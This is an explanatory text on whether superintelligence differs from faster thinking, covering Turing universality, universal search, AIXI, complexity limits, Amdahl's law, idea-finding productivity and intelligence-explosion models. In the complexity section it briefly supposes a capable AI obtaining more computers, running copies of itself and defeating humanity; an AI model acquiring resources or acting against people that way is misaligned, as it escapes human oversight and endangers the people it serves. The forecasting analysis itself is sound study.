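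The chip can work on many requests in parallel during those 20 milliseconds, but it still has to produce each answer one token at a time, and this serial speed limits how fast it can complete a long chain of reasoning. Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This shows that nobody can infer the speed of an actual AI system from the speed of its transistors, though it doesn't refute the calculation on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, which concerns what hardware could do in principle.

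The discussion under the post also gives real examples of how much the ratio varies between tasks. A fast typist writes about one word a second, and a language model at 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20, so the model is about 20 times faster. At multiplying whole numbers, computers are at least ten billion times faster than people. A program can also match human ability and still be slower. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary home computers needed far more time than the best humans to play equally well.

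The figure of 50 tokens a second is now out of date. A year after Erdil's post, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI researchers in 2027 to run at about 400 tokens a second, and at up to 2,000 on specialised chips. How this compares with human speed depends on the conversion. Situational Awareness assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so 400 tokens a second is 240 times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only finished work, and estimate that it takes four copies running at 400 tokens a second to make one worker who completes tasks 30 times faster than the best human researchers.

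## What the theory of computation says about speed and ability

The theory of computation provides the strongest argument that superintelligence could only be faster thinking. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a list of rules. With the right rules and enough tape and time, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. So can a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time, because each step is simple. Every AI system is a program running on a computer, so a person could work through the same program by hand and get the same answers, only more slowly.

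The universality argument is named after the theorists' term for a machine that can run any program, a "universal" machine. Bostrom makes the argument in a note to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence. Katja Grace's reading group discussed the note and asked whether, if the argument holds, a quality superintelligence would be anything more than a very fast one.

### What working by hand would involve

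Suppose a person does one operation a second without stopping, and a chip does a trillion operations a second. A calculation of a trillion operations would take the person about 31,700 years and the chip one second. A calculation a million times longer would take the chip less than 12 days and the person about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

A million people could finish the trillion operations in 12 days, but only if the operations were independent of one another.

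One member of the reading group objected that people make too many mistakes to imitate a computer. Another replied that they could correct for mistakes by repeating steps. For example, if people get 5% of operations wrong at random, they could do each one 33 times and keep the majority answer. They would then have about a 96% chance of getting through a trillion operations without an error, but the work would take a million years.

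The universality argument therefore applies only to what people could do with unlimited time. It gives good reason to doubt that any computer program could solve a problem that a person with endless time and paper could not. It leaves open whether a machine could solve problems that people could not solve in any feasible time, or use methods that people lack. *Superintelligence 5* describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

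The argument applies to machines as well as people, so even a superintelligence could not identify every program that runs forever. A machine could escape such limits only if it used physics that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues note that most researchers assume there is no such physics, although Roger Penrose has suggested that explaining consciousness may require it.

### Why a better method is unlike a faster worker

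A better method can save far more time than any plausible increase in speed. Suppose a clerk sorts a million numbered cards by going through the entire pile each time to find the next card. That takes a million passes over a million cards, or a trillion steps, which is 31,700 years at one step a second. A clerk using merge sort would arrange the cards in sorted pairs, merge the pairs into sorted fours, and keep doubling. Twenty rounds are enough, because doubling 20 times gives just over a million. Each round handles a million cards, so the job takes about 20 million steps, or less than eight months.

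The first clerk would have to work 50,000 times faster to keep up, but only about 100 times faster if there were a thousand cards. The gain from a better method depends on the size of the pile, unlike the gain from working faster.

The reading group answered its own question similarly, saying that steady gains in speed shorten every task smoothly, while gains in quality can shorten some tasks abruptly. The group's example was an approximation algorithm, which quickly finds an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best one. Suppose a program divides a network into two parts to cut as many links as possible, and always gets within 20% of the maximum. Doubling its speed halves the time for every network. Improving its guarantee to 15% makes no difference to anyone who was satisfied with 20%, but someone who needed 15% and previously had to try every possible division may now get an answer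 in seconds instead of centuries.

It isn't always clear whether a gain is in speed or quality. Another member pointed out that a better clinical trial design looks like a gain in quality, but researchers could get an equally reliable result by running more trials with the old design. The two kinds of gain can be told apart only by looking across many tasks.

### Following steps and understanding them

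The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, extends the universality argument from calculating to understanding. The discussion post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up for both with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If no computer could remedy the obstacle, he argues, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

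The second half of this reply is circular. There could be an explanation that some other mind can grasp and people cannot, and the world would still be explicable. One commenter on the post observed that if there is something people cannot think of, they cannot notice it.

In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether everyone could explain whatever the smartest people can, and mentioned that more than a fifth of American adults struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, the obstacle is software, meaning knowledge and ways of thinking that a person could acquire. He argued that even a specialised part of the brain, such as one for mathematical insight, could only be another kind of computer, so an artificial part could replace it. He added that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than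 a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He conceded that some problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

Deutsch's claim is about what Bostrom calls indirect reach, because it counts people who have upgraded themselves with the machine's technology. It gives little information about what people can do before they upgrade, which is what matters for predicting when AI will solve a problem that people have not.

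Several commenters denied that carrying out a calculation is the same as understanding it. One recalled knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn the rules of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any operation a computer can. But a child doing this would have no idea what the operations were for, and might not notice if one was missing. Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

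This objection matters less if people only want the result. Someone who worked through an AI system's calculations by hand would get the same drug design, whether or not they understood it. But they would first need the AI system's program, and finding the right program is usually the hard part. One member of the reading group gave the example of a monkey with an unimaginably fast computer, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them.

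### Searching for the right program

For many problems, there is a way to find the right program without any insight. The mathematician Leonid Levin and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff showed that a single procedure, universal search, can solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check, if a solution exists. It runs all possible programs side by side, shortest first, and checks everything they produce. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. If *A* is the best program for the problem, then the time universal search needs is at most about

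$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x)$$

Here *x* is the case to be solved, *T*<sub>A</sub> is the time *A* takes on it, and ℓ(*A*) is the length of *A* in bits. If *A* is 20 bits long, universal search may take a million times as long as *A*. If *A* is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A problem that *A* solves in one second could then take universal search trillions of times the age of the universe.

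Universal search makes the universality argument stronger, because a person with unlimited time would not even need to be clever enough to find the right method. It also shows how much time cleverness saves. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, worked out how learning reduces the search. They proved that

$$\log_2 \frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h \mid D)} = I(h : D)$$

where *h* is a sequence of steps that solves the problem, *D* is the data the system has learned from, and τ is the time the search takes, without the data on top and with it underneath. *I*(*h* : *D*) is the information that the data and the solution share, measured as the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution.

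A searcher tries likely sequences before unlikely ones. Each bit that learning removes from the description of the right sequence makes the searcher consider that sequence twice as likely, which halves the time needed to find it. Ten useful bits cut the time by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, so a search that would have taken six weeks takes about an hour. Achille and Soatto point out that a few words suggesting a helpful technique could be enough to produce such a speedup.

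Learning often works by naming something useful. Mathematicians who keep repeating the same steps turn them into a theorem, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which they can then use as a single step. Every later proof that relies on the theorem becomes shorter to describe and easier to find.

Lucky guesses don't count as learning on this measure. Suppose a system is looking for a 20-bit password, which has about a million possibilities. It could guess the first ten bits and try all 1,024 ways of completing them. Each attempt would take about a thousandth as long as a full search, but only about one in a thousand would start with the right guess. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful attempt by its probability, which gives both methods the same search time.

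### How much speed a useful bit is worth

The theorem shows how much extra speed is needed to make up for a lack of knowledge. If two systems search in the same way but one has learned ten more useful bits about a problem, the other can catch up by running about a thousand times faster. If the difference is 100 bits, it would have to run about 10<sup>30</sup> times faster, which is far beyond any foreseeable hardware. So speed can always make up for a lack of knowledge on problems like these in principle, but a fairly small difference in knowledge can make a problem unsolvable in practice.

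The theorem also undermines the idea of a single multiplier for all problems, because the speed-up depends on how much a system's past data have in common with the solution to each one. The same system may have 40 useful bits for one problem, which make it a trillion times faster, and none for another.

Achille and Soatto expect learning to help most with long solutions. In human writing, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next grows roughly as the length to the power of 0.8. If solutions behave like text, making a solution ten times longer multiplies the limit on useful bits by about 6.3. If learning could make the search for a short solution at most a thousand times faster, it could make the search for one ten times longer at most about 10<sup>19</sup> times faster. These numbers assume an ideal learner, and nobody knows whether solutions to scientific problems follow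 the same pattern as ordinary text.

High test scores don't necessarily show that a system has learned anything. A system with unlimited time could play perfect chess without training, by following every possible line of play to the end. Achille and Soatto call a system that relies on such brute force a "savant" and argue that researchers should measure success per unit of time or computation. By that standard, two systems with the same score could have very different abilities.

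The theorem applies only when a computer can check the solution, for example by running tests on software or a proof checker on a proof. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this is narrow, because most real problems also involve learning what counts as a good answer. Nobody has an automatic test for a good theory of justice, for example. In laboratory science, a test may exist but be slow. If each check takes an hour in one laboratory, trying a million candidates one at a time would take more than a century, however fast the machine proposes them.

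### AIXI, the theoretical ceiling

AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, can also handle tasks it has to learn about as it goes. It starts by treating every environment a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world and giving simpler descriptions more weight. As observations come in, it increases the weight of the descriptions that predicted them well and reduces the weight of the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward, averaged over all the descriptions.

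Suppose AIXI has pulled a lever ten times and received a reward each time. This history fits both a lever that always gives a reward and one that stops at the eleventh pull. The second is more complicated, and if its description is ten bits longer, AIXI assigns the first 1,024 times the probability and will probably pull the lever again.

AIXI has the highest score on average, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI starts out ignorant and has to learn from observations, so it would make wrong predictions early on even with unlimited computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, this sets a limit on how efficiently any intelligent system can learn from data. A machine that already made the best possible use of its evidence would gain nothing by thinking about it for longer, and would have to collect more evidence to improve.

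Neither a computer nor a person with unlimited paper can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly. Programs can only approximate AIXI, and the universality argument applies to any program that people can build. Because nobody could build AIXI itself, it is not an example of a machine with greater absolute reach than people.

The original version of AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world or reason about other agents like itself, though researchers have since proposed an extension that can. Critics also question whether average performance over every computable world is a good guide to how useful an agent would be in ours.

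### Whether more computation would be enough

In theory, some programs that approximate AIXI would become superintelligent with enough computation, because they are guaranteed to improve as they get more of it. But brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each further gain.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that, in practice, progress depends on better search. Strong chess engines examine only a tiny fraction of possible continuations because they have good methods for selecting the promising ones. All effective search relies on assumptions about where the answer is likely to be, and those assumptions can rule out the right answer. For example, a program that tries only straight lines will never find that a planet moves in an ellipse. More computation can't overcome a limit of this kind, so somebody has to change the method.

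Genewein and colleagues allow for one important exception. If individual AI systems stopped improving at about human level while computing power continued to grow, developers could run millions of copies. A well-organised group of copies might then outperform any human organisation, even if no member was a genius. The researchers don't know whether this would work for most research problems or only for a narrow set that groups can divide up easily.

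They also do not settle whether more computation and better methods are sharply different or one can substitute for the other. For tasks with checkable solutions, Achille and Soatto's theorem suggests that the two are interchangeable, but that replacing each useful bit of knowledge doubles the computation required.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, has proposed a more fundamental obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Current AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. The model would have no calculus, no theory of gravitation and no electromagnetism, and they think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If Lerchner is right, current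 systems may be superhuman only in speed and memory.

Universal search gives a reason to doubt that this barrier is absolute. It would eventually run every program, including those that use concepts nobody has thought of, so for problems whose solutions can be checked, the only barrier is how long the search takes. Concepts about the physical world are harder, because a system has to test them by experiment.

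### Whether complexity puts a cap on superintelligence

Some critics argue that even a far more intelligent machine would achieve little more than people do. They draw on complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* attributes versions of this argument to the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. As the paper summarizes it, most important problems become steeply harder as they grow, so even the best machine could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Solving those would bring only slightly greater rewards, so the long-term effects would be small.

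If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. Naam gives the example of chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s.

This is a good argument against relying on speed alone, but it is much weaker against better methods, which several of Branwen's replies concern. Results in complexity theory usually describe the time needed to find an exact answer in the worst case, while people often need only a good answer to an ordinary case. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and the number of possible routes becomes astronomical after a few dozen cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711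 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest.

Another option is to change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Strong encryption may be practically impossible to break by calculation, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often avoided the calculation by stealing keys or tampering with computers. Some supposed limits also depend on unproved assumptions that may be wrong. In October 2026, an AI refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

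Branwen also argues that complexity theory ignores how fast a particular machine runs, so two systems facing the same steep growth in difficulty can still differ enormously in what they achieve. A capable AI system could also obtain more computers or run more copies of itself. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not a quick way to solve every hard problem.

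Branwen also disputes that small advantages have small effects. In 2016 the leading chess program had a rating of 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in each game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. In science, however, a slightly better researcher doesn't necessarily get all the rewards, so this reply is most convincing in direct competition.

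Genewein and colleagues agree that complexity theory puts few useful limits on superintelligence. No machine will be able to play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but a program can beat people without playing perfectly. To establish a practical limit, theorists would have to identify important problems that are hard to solve exactly and have no good approximate solutions. They know much less about how well problems can be approximated, and for many problems the only way to find out may be to look for an approximation and test it.

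## Models of how speed and ability shorten research

In a pure calculation, a better method can save far more time than a faster machine, but research also involves waiting for experiments. Several models estimate how much speed, skill and the number of researchers each contribute to progress.

### Attempts, thinking time and physical time

This simple model is an illustration, not taken from the literature or fitted to data. It treats a research project as a series of attempts. Each attempt consists of thinking time, when researchers choose an idea and plan a test, and physical time, when they run the test and wait for the result.

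$$\text{total time} = \text{attempts} \times \left(\frac{\text{thinking time}}{\text{speed-up}} + \text{physical time}\right)$$

Suppose people would need forty attempts, each with six months of thinking and a three-month experiment. The project takes them 30 years.

A system that thinks a thousand times faster gets through each six months of thinking in about four and a half hours. It still has to wait three months for every experiment, so the project takes about ten years.

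A system that thinks at human speed but chooses its ideas well enough to succeed on the fourth attempt would finish in three years, seven years before the system that thinks a thousand times faster. A system with both advantages would need about one year, nearly all of it spent waiting.

Using more systems can shorten the project by the same amount. If a group of fast systems runs ten attempts at once, it finishes all forty in four rounds of three months, which is also about a year. But this works only if no attempt depends on the result of another in the same round. If every attempt builds on the one before, the extra systems don't help, and the project takes ten years again.

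| Who does the research | Attempts needed | Attempts at once | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 1 | 9 months | 30 years |
| A system that thinks 1,000 times faster | 40 | 1 | 3 months | 10 years |
| A system that chooses better | 4 | 1 | 9 months | 3 years |
| A system that does both | 4 | 1 | 3 months | 1 year |
| Ten fast systems side by side | 40 | 10 | 3 months | 1 year |

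Each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence changes a different part of the calculation. Speed shortens the thinking, numbers allow parallel attempts, and quality reduces how many attempts the project needs. The last two rows of the table end on the same date, so an observer would have to count the experiments to tell whether ten fast systems or one clever system did the work. The ten fast systems need ten laboratories and run forty experiments, while the clever system needs one laboratory and runs four.

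*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog from the time of GPT-4, uses an old puzzle to show that a fast thinker can use a longer method without others noticing. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until the wheels meet. To find how far it flies, one can work out each leg (12 miles, then a fifth of that, then a fifth again) and add up the infinite series. It is much quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered the puzzle immediately. The questioner assumed he knew the shortcut, but von Neumann had summed the series.

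*Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The figure would be about three if researchers must collect a steady run of small results before each breakthrough becomes possible, but it could be a thousand if they routinely miss breakthroughs that their existing data would support. In the attempts model, the figure depends on how many of the forty attempts were avoidable.

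### Amdahl's law

The fast system's disappointing result is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Thinking takes up two-thirds of the thirty-year project. Making it a thousand times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 2.99, and making it instantaneous would speed it up by a factor of three. In a field where thinking takes up 99% of the time, the maximum speedup would be a factor of 100.

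Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out that a system can exceed such a ceiling by choosing better experiments. If it chose perfectly and thought instantly, the project would need only one experiment and take three months, which is 120 times faster than people.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents. The agents can divide up the routine parts of a job, but a person has to think through the novel parts one at a time, so adding agents stops helping once the routine work takes almost no time. The paper also gives a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that extra capacity can go into doing more jobs instead of finishing one sooner. In the example above, the fast system waits three months after every four and a half hours of thought. Meanwhile, it could plan experiments for about 500 other projects, if there were laboratories to run them. Each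 project would still take ten years, but hundreds would finish together. Forecasts of how much science AI will produce can therefore be far more dramatic than forecasts of when it will solve any particular problem.

The model also assumes that physical work can't be sped up, which is too strict. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that AI could speed up mainly cognitive tasks about 100 times and mainly physical ones 25 times. At those rates, all forty attempts would take about seven months. Physical work would still take up two-thirds of that time, which fits the argument in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that physical evidence becomes one of the main constraints once reasoning is abundant.

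### Why a harder task can make the advantage look larger

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated software agents testing a set of hypotheses. Ability affects only which hypothesis an agent chooses to test, and every test takes the same time. A useful hypothesis raises the agent's score and may unlock others that depend on it. The "superintelligent" agent picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, while the ordinary agent picks the best one 10% of the time.

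On an easy task, where both agents began with most of the knowledge they needed, the ordinary agent took 22.0 steps on average, 1.8 times as many as the superintelligent agent's 12.2. Luuk then made the task noisy by adding three worthless hypotheses for every real one. The ordinary agent now took 97.8 steps, 7.5 times as many as the superintelligent agent's 13.1.

The superintelligent agent took slightly longer on the noisy task, while the ordinary agent took more than four times as long because most of its random picks were now worthless. Someone who saw only the two ratios might wrongly expect the superintelligent agent to finish the noisy task sooner.

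A short calculation shows where the ratio comes from. If a share *u* of the available hypotheses is useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one more often than the ordinary agent by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1u}{0.1 + 0.9u}$$

The factor is only 1.7 when half the hypotheses are useful, because random picks often succeed, but it rises to 6.2 when one in twenty is useful. It approaches 9 as useful hypotheses become very rare, because the superintelligent agent makes a deliberate choice nine times as often. The simulated ratios don't follow this formula exactly, since the mix of hypotheses changes as the agents test them.

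This ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defined intelligence, so it isn't evidence of how large a real system's advantage could be. The two agents also end up with about the same score after confirming about the same number of hypotheses, so the more intelligent one only gets there sooner. The list of hypotheses is fixed from the start, and neither agent can add to it.

The agents also cannot invent a quicker test. Luuk defends this assumption by arguing that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers have to test before relying on it. That is true, but testing the method may take little time compared with the time it saves. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make all later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

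### Ideas that get harder to find

The attempts model and the simulation both describe a single project. Over decades, the projects themselves change, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more effort it takes to keep up the same rate of progress. They defined research productivity as

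$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so productivity per researcher fell by the same factor. The estimate depends on whose research they count. Their most conservative measure gives a factor of 8, and counting only the chipmakers Intel and AMD gives 352. They found similar declines in research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease. For the whole US economy, they estimated that research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

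*Must-Read*, a short comment published by Equitable Growth, objects to calling this "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that doubling their density takes more people than it did then. Each researcher's output would have risen enormously if it were measured by transistors added instead of doublings. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, call this "just a convenient definition", and say that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

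On either reading, a larger workforce does not produce a lasting speed-up of the same size. Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times over the period, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If the industry suddenly had ten times as much research effort and then kept it constant, the next doubling would take about two and a half months instead of two years. Each later doubling would take longer, and after 17 doublings, about 12 years later, the pace would be back to one every two years. Those 17 doublings would have taken 34 years at the historical pace, so the tenfold workforce would have sped up progress less than threefold, even if the extra researchers never duplicated one another's work and never had to wait for equipment.

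Bloom and colleagues use pay to measure researchers' ability. They divide research spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of average graduates the same money would have hired. A scientist who costs twice that average counts as two researchers. This sensibly allows for employers hiring less talented people as a field expands, but it treats a genius as equivalent to some number of ordinary researchers.

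### When the researchers are software

A human workforce grows slowly, so a field whose problems keep getting harder may slow down. AI research could be different, because better AI software provides more AI workers to do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the amount of computing hardware stayed the same.

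The report illustrates the feedback with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
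| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling needs three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling needs one and a half times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress before that.

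The model's key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days when *r* is 0.7, and 19, 12 and 7.6 days when *r* is 3.

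Estimates of *r* from past data vary widely. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition but 0.8 for computer chess, which would mean a fizzle. After allowing for improvements that these measurements miss, Forethought guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made past improvements while growing computing power let them run more and larger experiments each year. The model identifies *r* as the quantity to measure, but this range allows either a fizzle or an explosion.

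The toy example includes only efficiency gains, which are quantitative because they add more copies of the same kind of researcher. The full model also includes capability gains, but converts them into the same unit. A capability improvement counts as one doubling if it raises the AI's total output of thinking as much as doubling its efficiency would. Forethought notes that new capabilities have mattered much more than efficiency in making AI useful, but accounts for them only with a rough adjustment to an efficiency-based estimate of *r*, guessing that including them might double it.

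### How long each cycle takes

The infinite progress in the toy example depends on cycles that keep getting shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this requirement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many earlier models assume that an AI system's ability *A* grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where *k* and *p* are constants. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, meaning that ability always takes the same time to double. If *p* is even slightly above 1, ability becomes infinite by a definite date. These equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice developers have to design and train each AI system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

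If every cycle of improvement takes at least a day, only a limited number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, however large, so ability is finite on every date. It can still grow faster than exponentially. If ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising in this way, it eventually overtakes any exponential curve.

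Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, because each doubling also halves the time needed for the next. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. But if the second cycle takes a half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and the fourth a quarter as long as the first, the total time grows without limit and growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

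Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software tools around an AI model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. The quick cycles change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. Ord suggests that growth would be faster than exponential while AI shortens the cycles, then rapid but exponential once they cannot get any shorter, and would finally plateau. Faster thinking cannot reduce the minimum cycle time, just as it cannot shorten the three-month experiment in the attempts model.

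Even without an explosion, Ord warns, a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research, like the one Aschenbrenner forecast, could be dangerously fast.

### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord also criticises earlier models in which *A* stands for computational efficiency, because they leave out the growth of intelligence itself. They describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of the same kind. They may still be useful as lower bounds, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

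Modelling intelligence would require a scale for it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Chess has a well-established rating scale, but even there the same progress can correctly be described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. If a program gains 50 rating points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, by about a third each year.

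A measure can even become infinite when nothing very dramatic has happened. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making them, even though its accuracy has only reached 100%. Similarly, the multiplier is infinite for any problem that people would never solve, however hard the problem was for the AI system.

Genewein and colleagues forecast growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, so effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold if this continued for a decade. They cannot say how much this would increase ability. Capabilities would grow exponentially if they rose in proportion to computation,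 but there would be only ten new capabilities if each needed ten times as much computation as the last.

Part of their forecast doesn't depend on the answer. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if the best systems never learned to do anything new.

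### Whether the models can represent a qualitative change

The models of whole fields can represent practical reach as a large enough increase in labour or efficiency. They represent a new method only by the time or labour it saves, and none predicts when a system will find one.

These models cannot represent absolute reach, the ability to solve problems that no number of copies of an earlier system could solve. Forethought's model would require expressing this ability as a number of extra copies, which is impossible by definition. Ord's equations don't need this conversion, because *A* can stand for any measure of ability. But they describe only how *A* changes, and don't specify which problems a system can solve at each level.

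The attempts model can represent the difference if each attempt has a fixed chance of success. If the chance is one in 40, a project takes 40 attempts on average. If it is one in a million, people who take nine months per attempt would need about 750,000 years on average, which puts the problem out of reach in practice, and if it is zero, they will never solve the problem.

The record of past human attempts is not enough to tell these last two cases apart. A researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of failing a thousand times in a row, almost the same as a researcher with no chance at all. Centuries of failure are therefore weak evidence that people could never solve a problem.

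To predict when an AI system will solve the problem, a forecaster needs to estimate its chance of success on each attempt and the length of its experiments. If the chance is one in four and each attempt requires a three-month experiment, the system needs about a year on average, whether people would have taken 750,000 years or would never have succeeded.

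## What differences between living minds suggest

Chimpanzees seem unable to produce a theory of electromagnetism, no matter how many work on it or for how long. Yet they are our close relatives, so a fairly small biological change seems to have opened up whole fields of knowledge to humans. If another change of that kind is possible, a machine with it might solve problems that people never would.

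In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) developed this argument in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled a future economy full of copied human minds. Yudkowsky objected that if the number of minds mattered most, ten chimpanzees should be able to replace a person. He ranked larger and faster brains above more brains, and better-designed brains above both. He also guessed that researchers with brains four times as large would usually achieve much more than four times as many researchers with normal brains, though he admitted to "considerable handwaving".

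Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't isolate the effect of the brain, because humans also have language, schools and libraries. A person who grew up without them wouldn't produce physics either. The argument therefore depends on how much of the difference in ability comes from the individual brain.

### Brain size and evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky doubts that size explains much of the difference in intelligence, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly. If simply enlarging the brain had been enough, our ancestors would have evolved from *Australopithecus*, an early relative, into modern humans in far less than five million years. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

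He still infers something about the value of thinking from brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the body would go on using less energy for thinking and the brain would shrink over generations. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

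Yudkowsky also sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took evolution much longer than the last. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to become *Homo erectus*. This counts against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level. But he calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and nobody can measure how much cleverer each species was than the one before.

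Other researchers give more weight to size. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) reports that humans have more neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, than any other species in its data, largely because we are large-bodied primates. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that people differ from apes mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention.

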